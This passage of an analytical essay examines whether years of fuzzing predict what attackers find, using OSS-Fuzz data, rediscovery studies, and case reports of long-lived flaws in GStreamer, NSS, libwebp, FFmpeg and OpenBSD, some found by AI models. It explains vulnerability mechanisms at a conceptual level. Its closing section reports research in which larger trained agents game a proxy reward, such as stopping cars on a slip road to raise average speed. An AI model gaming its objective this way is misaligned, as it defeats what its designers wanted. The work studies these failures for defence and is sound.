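The conclusion is probably right, but the 9.2% is weak evidence for it. That figure is the share of fuzzer bugs that resemble published flaws, and the share of published flaws that a fuzzer could find might be much higher or lower. Successful fuzzing could also reduce the figure, because a project that removes all its buffer overflows before release has none to announce. Developers also rarely announce what OSS-Fuzz finds. Ding and Le Goues found only 98 bugs with an entry in CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. The categories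 that Keller and colleagues could not match to any type of crash are more informative. They include access control, permissions, passwords and other credentials, and cryptography.

### How quickly they find them

Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection, and 5.3 days from detection to repair. Keller and colleagues found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days when developers fixed it, although they typically took only two days once they had the report.

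These figures differ mainly because the researchers measured from different starting points. Ding and Le Goues used the date OSS-Fuzz assigns by rerunning the crashing input on older builds. Keller and colleagues traced each bug to the source code change that probably caused it, and found that 47% of the bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. They could trace only 8,114 of 44,102 reports this way, so 324 days is a rough figure. But the two results are consistent if OSS-Fuzz catches new bugs quickly and also found many old ones when projects first adopted it.

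*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. In 36% of projects, the first session found a bug. The share had dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2.2% for thousands of sessions. At that rate, a project that runs one session a day would find bugs on about eight days a year.

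If the programs had stayed the same, the rate should have fallen further, because the effort needed for new discoveries grows exponentially. But developers keep changing their code. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues that attributes 77% of OSS-Fuzz's bugs to recent changes. Keller's dates imply a smaller share, but either way a clean result applies to the version tested and becomes less informative with each update. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the code kept growing while the number of lines that the fuzzers ran stayed nearly constant, so the tested share shrank steadily.

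Finding a bug quickly also helps only if somebody fixes it, and attackers can start from public reports of bugs that remain unfixed. When Ding and Le Goues collected their data, 22% of the bugs were public and unfixed, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. Many were bugs that the fuzzer could not reproduce reliably, and developers left 86% of such bugs unfixed.

### When a fuzzer finds almost nothing

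Fuzzers found little in many of the projects in the OSS-Fuzz records. Only 43% of the 1,311 projects had at least ten resolved bug reports. Some of the others had joined recently. For the rest, Shirai and colleagues (2026) argue that when OSS-Fuzz finds almost nothing over a long period, a faulty set-up or a shallow fuzz target is more likely than an absence of bugs. Set-ups often fail. According to *Raise or Check?*, one analysis of the service's logs found that about 9.4% of builds failed, and a fuzzer cannot test a version that fails to build.

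A lull in bug discoveries can be misleading, as it was for ImageMagick and its offshoot GraphicsMagick, two popular image-handling libraries. Researchers had fuzzed and audited both extensively, and one of them, Hanno Böck, wrote that Google's review had fixed most of ImageMagick's bugs and that the trivial ones were gone. Gaynor and a colleague added the libraries to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. According to Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, the service began finding security issues within hours of each addition and went on to find more than 425, of varying severity.

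Gaynor gives several reasons, which correspond to different ways of missing a flaw:

- The new set-up had a separate fuzz target for each image format, of which each library supports more than 100. This helped the fuzzers to reach code that earlier testers may have neglected.
- Google ran roughly 30 processor cores per target, indefinitely, where an earlier tester might have rented a large machine for a week. The fuzzers therefore had more chances to trigger a flaw in code they had already reached.
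- Most earlier testers used AddressSanitizer, which does not notice when a program uses memory before putting anything in it. OSS-Fuzz also ran MemorySanitizer, which does. Some flaws that had been unrecognised became visible.
- OSS-Fuzz reported slow runs and memory leaks as bugs. Security researchers often ignore these, but fixing them lets the fuzzer run faster and get further.

Nobody tested these changes separately, so we can't tell how many of the 425 issues each one accounts for. Böck's remark was also a reasonable prediction about an attacker with the earlier testers' tools, who would have found few easy bugs. It was of very little use for predicting what an attacker with a better set-up would find, and within months Google had shown how much such an attacker could have found.

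Better fuzzing set-ups keep producing similar results. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used language models to write new fuzz targets, which covered 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including one that had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. In 2026, FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reported an audit of 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 submitted corrections. It also described 472 new harnesses for libraries that the Chromium browser uses, and 30 reported vulnerabilities. The tools' own makers chose to publish these results, but it's hard to see how they could have found the flaws if earlier fuzzing had already found them all.

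### Two estimates of rediscovery

OSS-Fuzz's statistics cover only flaws that defenders find. To learn whether attackers find the same flaws, researchers have studied rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone already knows about. Two American studies in 2017 estimated very different rediscovery rates.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained data on zero-days (more than 200, according to Defense Daily) from a private group that had built exploits for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. For this stockpile, the rate was 5.7% in a year.

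In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied reports of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are found independently by at least two parties within a year.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 200 zero-days | Over 4,300 reported vulnerabilities |
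| Who found the flaw first | One private group that built exploits | Anyone who reported it to the developers |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else finds it and makes it public | Somebody else reports it too |
| Rate within a year | 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study could observe. Ablon and Bogart could not count cases where a foreign intelligence service found one of the private group's flaws and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly objects that the study measures how often zero-days become public, which is not quite what worries critics of government stockpiles. So 5.7% probably underestimates how often anyone else finds the same flaw.

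The private group had also chosen flaws that were worth turning into exploits, whereas a public bug tracker includes easy flaws as well. Many people are paid to look for flaws in Chrome and Android. Two people are more likely to find the same flaw when it is an easy one in a popular product than when it is an obscure one in a less popular product.

In their joint presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) pointed out that the time period matters too. In the RAND data, fewer than 1% of the flaws became public within 90 days, but 40% did over the lifetime of the dataset. A government that keeps a flaw secret for three months therefore takes a much smaller risk than one that keeps it secret for a decade.

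The RAND figures are also harder to reconcile with each other than they look. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter of them did not last 1.51 years, according to the key findings that Durusau quotes. If each flaw had a steady 5.7% chance of becoming public every year, only about 8% would be gone by then:

1 − 0.943^1.51 ≈ 0.08

Software upgrades probably explain some of the difference, because they can make an exploit useless even if nobody has noticed the flaw. The Intercept (2017) describes the short-lived quarter as exploits that developers either patched or made obsolete. A stockpile at any one time also mostly contains flaws that have already survived for a while, so it understates the risk to a new one. Brown, who worked for the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the long lifetimes in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study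 Finds*, putting the average nearer to one year and the maximum at three.

Commentators mostly read these studies as advice on whether governments should keep flaws secret. The RAND study is more useful to testers as a comparison of what attackers and defenders find. The private group did the work of an attacker, and the people who later published its flaws were mostly doing the work of defenders. So the 5.7% is roughly the share of one capable attacker's flaws that everyone else's public work uncovered in a year. The 15% to 20% measures how often people who report bugs to the same few companies find the same ones.

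Searchers who use similar methods may find more of the same flaws, which would fit the other evidence. These two studies can't establish this, because their samples also differ in difficulty and in how many people were looking.

### Newer estimates

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger sample of 25,358 valid security reports from Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and 6,066 from Firefox, up to September 2022. They removed repeat reports by the same person, then calculated the share of flaws that more than one person had reported.

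| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in released versions | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in versions still under development | 4.3% | 12.4% |

These rates are closer to the 1% to 9% found in earlier studies than to the estimate by Herr and his colleagues, but a small change in method can change them a lot. Chromium had about 18 duplicate reports for every 100 original ones, which appears to be twice the rate in the table. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the duplicates can report the same few flaws, and only about half of Chromium's reports identify the version, which is needed for the table.

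Atefi and colleagues also found that a flaw is most likely to be rediscovered in the first few days after its first report, and that the chance then drops quickly and levels off. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. A single average rate does not show this difference. An attacker may well already have an easy flaw when a tester finds it, whereas a tester who finds a hard one may be the only person who knows about it for years.

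### Whether AI tools have raised the rate

More searchers should produce disproportionately more duplicate discoveries. Suppose ten people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 40%, and the chance that two or more do is 9%. With twenty people, they rise to 64% and 26%. Doubling the number of searchers increases the number of flaws found by 60% but triples the number found by two or more people.

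*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Zrahia and colleagues that found a disproportionate increase in valid duplicate reports during the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people took up bug hunting. AI tools have since caused another surge in reports. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for bug hunters, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, and the software project curl ended its rewards in January 2026 after a surge of AI-generated reports.

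Many of these reports are worthless, though, and do not count as rediscoveries. Oyama and colleagues give no rate of valid duplicates for the AI period, and nobody else appears to have published one for 2025 or 2026. An increase is likely, particularly if many hunters use the same few models, but for now it is an inference.

A small experiment suggests that different models do not necessarily find the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a test with six known bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Three other models had three attempts at each bug, and an attempt counted only if the model identified the right location, cause, trigger and impact.

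| Model | Successful attempts | Different bugs found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 6 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 6 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | $3.50 |

Six bugs are too few to estimate a general rate, and a newer model or a larger budget might change the result. Still, a defender who had run only Kimi K2 would have had no warning of any of them, even after 18 attempts.

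### The flaws that attackers used

Rediscovery rates cover flaws that people find, but most flaws never turn up in an attack. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 exploited flaws among all the Chromium and Firefox reports, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. They compared these with the flaws that outside bug hunters reported.

Errors in handling memory buffers were the most common type of exploited flaw in both browsers. They were also the most common type that bug hunters reported in Firefox and the second most common in Chromium. But the exploited flaws were more severe. In Firefox, 62.5% had the highest severity rating, compared with 25.8% of the flaws hunters reported. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected released versions, compared with 78.9% of those hunters reported.

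These differences could arise even if attackers and bug hunters search the same way, because an attacker has little use for a flaw that does no damage or is in a version ordinary people haven't installed. XPConnect, the part of Firefox with the most exploited flaws, rarely appeared in the hunters' reports, which is a better clue that attackers search differently. But with only 18 exploited Firefox flaws, one busy attacker could have produced that result.

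Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, reviewed the zero-days that investigators had caught in use. She counted how many were variants, meaning close relatives of flaws that were already known, and found 6 of 24 for 2020 and 17 of 41 for 2022. The change may not be a trend, because the numbers are small and deciding what counts as a close relative is partly subjective.

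A variant can arise when developers block the particular input in a bug report without correcting the underlying mistake, so that a slightly different input still works. It can also arise when the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code, or when a later change undoes the repair. For example, developers fixed a flaw in Apple's Safari browser in 2013, reintroduced it in 2016 and fixed it again in 2022, after attackers had used it.

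For these flaws, testing had given useful information about what attackers would do, but the follow-up was inadequate. A developer who receives a bug report can search the rest of the program for the same mistake and check that the repair covers every route to it. Stone judged that better patching and regression tests, which rerun old attacks on each new version, could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days that investigators caught in the first half of 2022. But 24 of the 41 zero-days for the whole year were not variants, so even perfect follow-up would have left attackers many flaws to exploit.

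No study seems to have measured, across a representative set, how many exploited flaws an ordinary fuzzer could have found. The closest available figure comes from Stone's review of 2021, in which 39 of the 58 zero-days, or 67%, involved memory corruption, the kind of flaw that fuzzers with sanitizers are best at recognising. This figure doesn't show whether a fuzzer would have reached or triggered those flaws. Keller and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison, since a fuzzer that finds one out-of-bounds write in a project may still be unable to find another. To settle the question, researchers would have to restore the vulnerable version for each exploited flaw and run the fuzzers that were available before the attack.

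### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these counts omit exploits that nobody has detected, and there could be many. The private group in the RAND study had more than 200 zero-days, while Stone's list for 2022 had 41. The group may never have used most of its exploits, but the comparison shows how many can exist outside the public record. The undetected exploits also probably differ from the detected ones, because investigators are better at spotting attacks that resemble earlier ones. This could make variants look more common than they are. Attackers with unfamiliar methods are more likely to stay off the list, and they are also the hardest for a tester to imitate.

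The records also omit the attacks that testing prevented. The 13,000 vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz has helped remove could have led to anything from a handful of attacks to thousands.

About 0.2% of the distinct flaws in the Chromium and Firefox data have known exploits. If the same were true of OSS-Fuzz's 13,000 flaws, fuzzing would have prevented the exploitation of about 27. At the RAND rate, other people would have found about 740 of the 13,000 within a year, and at the highest rate in *Taking Stock*, about 2,600. These estimates are rough, and none of the rates fits well. The browser rate is too low for this purpose because developers fixed most of those flaws before attackers could use them, and the rediscovery rates include people who would have reported the flaw. But preventing the exploitation of even 27 flaws would be a good result for a largely automated service.

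Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, argue that fuzzing remains necessary alongside AI tools that read source code, because those tools often raise false alarms and cost too much to run continuously on large projects. A fuzzer supplies an input that makes the program fail, so developers can check the report themselves. Kilian and Ingram work on the fuzzing service at Google and have an interest in promoting it, but such an input does help volunteers who have to sort through hundreds of doubtful reports.

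There is also some evidence that early testing makes the attacker's job harder. After allowing for how long flaws stayed unpatched, Atefi and colleagues found lower rediscovery rates in released browsers than in development versions, even though more outside hunters were reporting flaws in the released ones. They think testers remove many of the easy flaws during development, leaving ones that are harder to find. Development versions also contain more untested new code, so this may not be the whole explanation. If their explanation is broadly right, the flaws attackers exploit in a well-fuzzed program will tend to be ones that fuzzers are bad at finding.

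## Case reports of flaws that survived years of testing

To explain how a particular flaw lasted ten or twenty years in software that people kept testing, a researcher has to examine the flaw, list the tests that ran on nearby code and work out why none of them exposed it. Bug counts and rediscovery rates don't provide that detail. Several researchers have published such accounts of flaws that developers have since fixed.

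### Code that the fuzzers never ran

In 2024, Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab audited the multimedia framework GStreamer and found 29 new vulnerabilities. GStreamer had been fuzzed for seven years, but the fuzzers covered only about 19% of its code. According to GitHub, it had two active fuzz targets, while OpenSSL had 139. GitHub partly blames a false sense of confidence. Many developers are not security specialists, and once their project has joined OSS-Fuzz, they may feel Google is protecting it and stop checking what the fuzzers reach.

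GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists 29 flaws, of which twelve read memory outside the permitted area, eight write outside it, and seven dereference a null pointer. Ordinary fuzzing tools detect these three kinds of flaw once an input triggers them, so the oracle was not the reason they survived testing.

Producing such an input was harder. An MP4 video file consists of boxes inside other boxes, and each box begins with its own size. If a fuzzer adds ten bytes to a box three levels down, it has to correct three sizes, and its standard mutations don't do that. Morales therefore wrote a program that builds MP4 files from scratch. It generates a random tree of boxes, gives each box a type, fills in some data and calculates the sizes last. He gave the fuzzer about 4 million of these small files as seeds, and it found flaws in the MP4 and MKV code that earlier fuzzing had missed.

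Like the original testers, Morales used a fuzzer, but he had better seeds. An attacker could have done the same at any time in those seven years. GStreamer's next release contained more than 40 security fixes following the audit, according to the release note that Coopersmith (2025) forwarded to a security mailing list. The audit didn't find everything, though. GStreamer's *Security Advisory 2026-0050 (CVE-2026-18295, CVE-2026-18296)* (2026) describes memory errors in a tool from one of the two plugin collections that Morales had examined. The tool repairs damaged MP4 files, and it used the sizes recorded in the files' boxes without checking them.

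A project can also have good coverage and still leave out something important. Poppler, the library that displays PDFs in the document viewer Evince, had 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage, which GitHub considers above average. But the fuzzers received no feedback from several libraries that Poppler relies on, so they could not detect when an input reached new code there. The DjVu library that came with Evince was not in the fuzzing build, so the fuzzers could not have found its flaw.

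That flaw was simple. To decode a line of a scanned page, the library writes a list of run lengths into memory. In the code GitHub Security Lab published, the loop that writes the list stops when the runs have covered the width of the page, but it doesn't stop when the list is full. A malicious file can therefore make it write past the end of the list. Morales found the flaw, and his colleague Kevin Backhouse built a working exploit. Few people use DjVu files any more, but Backhouse (2025), in *CVE-2025-53367*, warns that Evince recognises a DjVu file even if its name ends in ".pdf", so a victim might think they were opening an ordinary PDF.

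GitHub's third case is Exiv2, a library that reads and writes the information stored with a photograph, such as the date and camera settings. Its developers joined OSS-Fuzz as part of security work that began in 2021, and the fuzzers found several vulnerabilities, but outside researchers still reported new ones in 2025. According to GitHub, researchers concentrate on the code that reads files, because attackers can obviously send a malicious file, and neglect the code that writes them. But a website that makes thumbnails of uploaded photographs may run the writing code on a stranger's file too. GitHub gives no coverage figures for this code, so the fuzzers may never have reached the flawed code, or may have run it without triggering the flaws.

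### Running a line of code and testing it

More fuzz targets would have helped GStreamer, but they don't always help. In 2021, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero found a flaw in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, even though coverage reports showed that the flawed code was well tested.

When NSS checked a digital signature, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer, large enough for the largest key its developers expected. The code checked only that the signature was as long as the key required. The sender also supplied the key, so an oversized key with a matching signature passed the check and overflowed the buffer. The extra bytes could overwrite the addresses of functions that the program was about to call. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical. Firefox was not affected, but Mozilla warned about other programs that check signatures with NSS, such as Thunderbird and LibreOffice.

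The mistake in Mozilla's NSS library dates from 2003 and became exploitable in 2012. By Ormandy's (2021) account, Mozilla did everything right. It fuzzed NSS itself, and the library was among the first to join OSS-Fuzz. Google's Chrome team fuzzed NSS separately until 2015, and a commercial tool had been checking the source code since at least 2008. The flaw was easy to trigger and for AddressSanitizer to detect.

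Ormandy found three reasons why the fuzzers missed it:

- Mozilla tested each component separately. One fuzz target decoded keys and similar objects from generated data, then threw them away without using them to check a signature.
- Other fuzz targets did run the code for checking certificates, but always with the same built-in certificates. They varied only the messages around them.
- The fuzzers limited each input to 10,000 bytes, although NSS accepts much larger ones.

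The third reason probably mattered least here. The key and signature in Ormandy's demonstration each take up about 2,100 bytes, so a malicious certificate would fit within the limit. The first two reasons were enough by themselves. Some targets could produce a dangerous key but never used it, and others used keys but could not change them. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the targets into one figure, so the vulnerable code appeared to be well tested even though no target could have triggered the flaw. Ormandy recommended reporting coverage separately for each target.

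He found the flaw with a fuzzer he had modified to record which functions had called the one now running, and to cut certificates into pieces and recombine them. He would have liked to credit these changes, but he doubted they were necessary and wrote that "even rudimentary fuzzing techniques" could have found the flaw earlier. If he is right, the testers could have found it by combining their existing methods differently.

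Coverage records only that a line has run, not which values it received, which steps came before it, or whether the program used the result.

GitHub recommends two finer measures of coverage. Context-sensitive coverage also records what ran just before, so a fuzzer keeps an input that calls the same functions in a new order. Value coverage divides a variable's possible values into ranges and counts reaching a new range as reaching new code. In the web server that fails at a padding of 4,312, this would make the fuzzer more likely to try many paddings instead of just one.

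Both measures have drawbacks. Context-sensitive coverage involves so many combinations that GitHub regards 60% as a very good score, whereas it recommends over 90% for ordinary coverage. Value coverage is practical only for a few variables, which an experienced person has to choose. The ranges also have to be narrow around the dangerous values, which the tester does not know in advance. For example, if one range runs from 4,000 to 5,000, a padding of 4,500 covers that range without causing a division by zero.

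### A flaw that attackers found first

A flaw in the image library libwebp is the clearest case of an attacker finding what fuzzing had missed. Apple's security team reported it to Google in September 2023, and within days Google released a fix for Chrome and warned that someone was already exploiting the flaw. The same week, the research group Citizen Lab described an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington, which it attributed to NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. Ben Hawkes, who analysed the flaw in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, thinks this attack probably used it, though the companies had published too little to confirm this.

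OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing libwebp for years, and Hawkes found that it covered the vulnerable part extensively. The way the decoder works helps explain why the fuzzing still missed the flaw.

1. A WebP image can store common values as short codes and rare values as longer ones. The file includes a description of the codes, from which the decoder builds five lookup tables.
2. All five tables go into one block of memory. The programmers had calculated in advance how large each table could get if its codes were valid, and reserved that much space. The last table, for example, could have at most 410 entries.
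3. The decoder writes the entries of a table as it builds it, and checks only at the end whether the codes were valid.
4. If the first four tables are valid and as large as possible, they fill their share of the block completely. An invalid fifth table can then write past the end of the block before the check rejects it.

The calculation in step 2 was correct for valid tables but didn't apply to invalid ones, which the decoder rejected only after writing them. Google's repair makes the decoder go through each table once without writing anything, so that it rejects invalid tables before writing them.

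A fuzzer has almost no chance of producing such a file by accident. The file must contain four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth with a very particular mistake. If one bit is wrong along the way, the decoder reports an ordinary error, with no indication that the file was close. Hawkes had trouble triggering the flaw even though he could study the fix. He first generated random code lengths, adjusted to favour large tables, and some of the tables were quite large, but none exceeded the reserved space. He needed about three full working days, and a lot of help from another researcher, to produce a file that triggered the flaw. After the attack, Google released a fuzzer for this part of the library, but it did not find the flaw when Hawkes ran it for a while.

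Nobody outside the attackers' team knows how they found the flaw, but Hawkes suspects that they read the code. A reader might notice that the decoder writes into the block without checking how much room is left, and eventually realise that nothing guarantees there is enough. If that is what happened, the attackers searched in a different way from the testers, and a larger fuzzing budget would have been a poor defence. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* makes a slightly stronger case for fuzzing, since fuzzers usually find memory errors like this one when they have enough time and can satisfy the conditions needed to reach them. Hawkes also allows that a white-box fuzzer, or an ordinary one with a very lucky seed, might do better.

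Hawkes contrasts libwebp with an earlier flaw in the font library FreeType, which attackers had also used against software that Google and others had fuzzed heavily. FreeType's fuzz targets did not call the library the way real programs do, and he thinks updated targets would have exposed the flaw. So even sophisticated attackers sometimes use flaws that defenders' tools could have found.

### Two old flaws that a language model found

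In April 2026, Anthropic published details of flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found by reading source code and running experiments. The researchers gave the model a copy of each program and, in effect, asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many instances of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a bug. Two of the published flaws had gone unnoticed for years, one for 16 and the other for 27.

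The first flaw was in FFmpeg, which browsers, phones and streaming services use to decode video. Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) describe two years of continuous fuzzing at Google, on 500 and later 2,000 processor cores, which led to 1,120 fixes. Even so, they advised people not to open untrusted video with FFmpeg until it was "fuzz clean". By then, the flaw that Mythos later found had been in the code for four years.

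Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how it works. The H.264 video format divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the block next door, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records which slice owns each position. Three decisions about this table combine to cause the flaw:

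- Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535.
- The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
- Before decoding starts, FFmpeg sets every entry to 65,535, which stands for "no slice owns this position".

A normal frame has only a few slices, so its slice numbers stay far below 65,535. But someone can construct a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so that the last is number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up the position beyond the edge, finds the marker 65,535 there and treats it as a match. It then handles a nonexistent neighbour as if it were real and writes outside its memory. The use of 65,535 as a marker dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

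According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. That figure counts how often the line ran, not how many different situations it ran in, so the line could run that often without triggering the flaw. Anthropic doesn't identify the line or explain the count. If the line runs once per block, a single high-definition frame accounts for about 8,000 runs, and five million would take only about 600 frames, none of which would need an unusual number of slices. A frame with 60,000 slices also runs the same code as one with 600, so coverage feedback doesn't steer a fuzzer toward adding more. And if each slice took up ten bytes, a file that triggered the flaw would be about 650 kilobytes, far larger than the files that fuzzers work with best.

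The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, since 1998. It involved how computers confirm that data has arrived. The sender numbers its bytes, and the receiver replies with the ranges it has received. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges the receiver hasn't confirmed yet. OpenBSD's code for updating this list contained two errors, each of which looked harmless.

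The first flaw was that OpenBSD checked the end of a confirmed range but not its start. If a receiver confirmed bytes −5 to 10, the effect was the same as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

The second error would occur if a single reply removed the only hole in the list and also required a new hole at the end. The code would then try to attach the new hole to the one it had just deleted, and the system would crash. This requires the confirmed range to start both at or before the old hole and after the highest byte confirmed so far. Since the hole comes before that byte, no ordinary number meets both conditions.

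But the byte numbers wrap around after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, where 2 comes after 12, 10 comes before it, and 6 is equally far in both directions. OpenBSD compared two byte numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives the right answer only if they are less than half the circle apart. The first error let an attacker name a start about halfway round. One comparison placed it before the hole and the other after the highest confirmed byte, so the supposedly impossible case occurred and the system crashed.

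Anyone who reviewed either error alone could reasonably have decided that it didn't matter. Anthropic says the flaw survived decades of human review, but its accounts don't mention any fuzzing of this particular code, so the case is stronger evidence about the limits of human review than about the limits of fuzzing. A dedicated fuzzer might have found the flaw. A rough calculation from the description suggests that, once a connection is in the right state, about one random start in a million would satisfy both comparisons if the gap between them is a few thousand bytes. A fuzzer could try that many in an afternoon, provided somebody had written the code to set up the connection.

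### Costs and severity

Carlini and colleagues say that the search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and also found several other important vulnerabilities. It cost roughly $10,000, so a well-funded attacker could easily afford either search.

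A flaw's age is a poor indicator of its severity. Anthropic itself does not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The OpenBSD flaw, the most serious the model found in that system, let an attacker repeatedly crash any machine that accepted connections, but not take control of it.

PiunikaWeb reported that FFmpeg's developers confirmed receiving real patches, so there is little doubt that the flaw existed. The claim about five million runs has no such confirmation. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security firm depthfirst later spent about $1,000, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic had spent, on an analysis that found 21 more flaws in FFmpeg. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video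 Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) describes another sixteen-year-old flaw, disclosed by the firm JFrog in July, that could let an attacker run code, which would make it considerably worse than the one Anthropic publicised. Both firms sell security products, so they have a reason to make their findings sound impressive, but FFmpeg plainly still had other serious flaws after all that fuzzing.

### Cases chosen because testing failed

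All seven programs are in this section because testing missed something in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often testing fails. Flaws that are found and fixed quickly rarely get case reports. Fuzzing helped remove the 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz counts, for example, and hardly any of them has one. In FFmpeg, a reader who looked only at the flaw that survived would miss the 1,120 fixes that came from Google's fuzzing.

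Even a few failures are enough to refute the claim that years of clean test results show a program is safe. Unlike totals, they can also show why the tests missed a flaw.

| Program | Who found the flaw | Main way of missing it | Would longer runs of the same tests have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GStreamer | A researcher with better seed files | Unreached | Probably not much |
| Evince's DjVu library | A researcher at the same lab | Out of bounds | No, the build left it out |
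| Exiv2 | Outside researchers | Unreached or untriggered | Unclear |
| NSS | A researcher with a modified fuzzer | Untriggered | No, no fuzz target could trigger it |
| libwebp | Unknown attackers | Untriggered | Very unlikely |
| FFmpeg | A language model | Untriggered | Very unlikely |
| OpenBSD | A language model | Untriggered | No relevant tests on record |

The last column involves some guesswork, but the testers don't seem to have simply stopped too early in any of these cases. This may be a selection effect, since a flaw that a few more weeks of fuzzing would have exposed rarely survives long enough to become famous.

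The table also has no flaw that survived mainly because testers lacked an oracle that could recognise it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them, and GitHub's researchers and Ormandy used fuzzers with similar oracles. Searches like these will not find a shop that accepts the same coupon twice. The published cases therefore probably understate how often flaws survive for lack of a suitable oracle.

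The published examples may also not be typical of the flaws that Mythos found. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, over 99% of those flaws were still unrepaired, and the researchers would not describe the unrepaired ones in detail. The published examples are ones that developers had fixed quickly and that Anthropic thought especially interesting.

Libwebp is the only one of the seven cases that shows a real attacker succeeding. Researchers found and reported the other flaws, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited them first. The cases are therefore good evidence of what a stronger tester would find, but weaker evidence of what an attacker would do. An attacker might not bother with a flaw as hard to exploit as FFmpeg's, and could get into many organisations more easily with a stolen password. However, investigators caught the libwebp attack by chance, on one person's phone.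 If they hadn't, the library might still look like a success for continuous fuzzing.

It is also unclear how much the FFmpeg and OpenBSD cases depended on one unusually capable model. Several people have since reported that cheaper tools can find the FFmpeg flaw. One of these tools used an older Claude model, worked only from the compiled program and cost under $12 to run. But its operator knew the flaw existed. He told the tool to look for memory errors in the H.264 code, and had improved its rules after a first attempt failed to connect the steps. Anthropic's model started with all of FFmpeg and no assurance that there was anything to find. Hints also made a large difference to the AI agent on the university network. A fair comparison would give the cheaper tools the whole program without hints, and count everything they found and the total cost.

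## What happened when stronger optimizers met tested AI objectives

Researchers can compare weak and strong attackers more cleanly on an AI objective than on a program like FFmpeg, because they can keep the objective fixed, change the optimizer, and check the results against what they wanted. Two groups did this in 2022, one with small simulated worlds and the other with language models, and came to rather different conclusions about whether anyone can predict the outcome.

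### Sudden changes in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they wrote a true reward, which expressed what a designer would want, and at least one flawed substitute, or proxy, making nine proxies in all. They trained agents on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. They made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

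In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true reward is for short journeys, but the agent is trained on a proxy that rewards a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road instead of merging. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, and they greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

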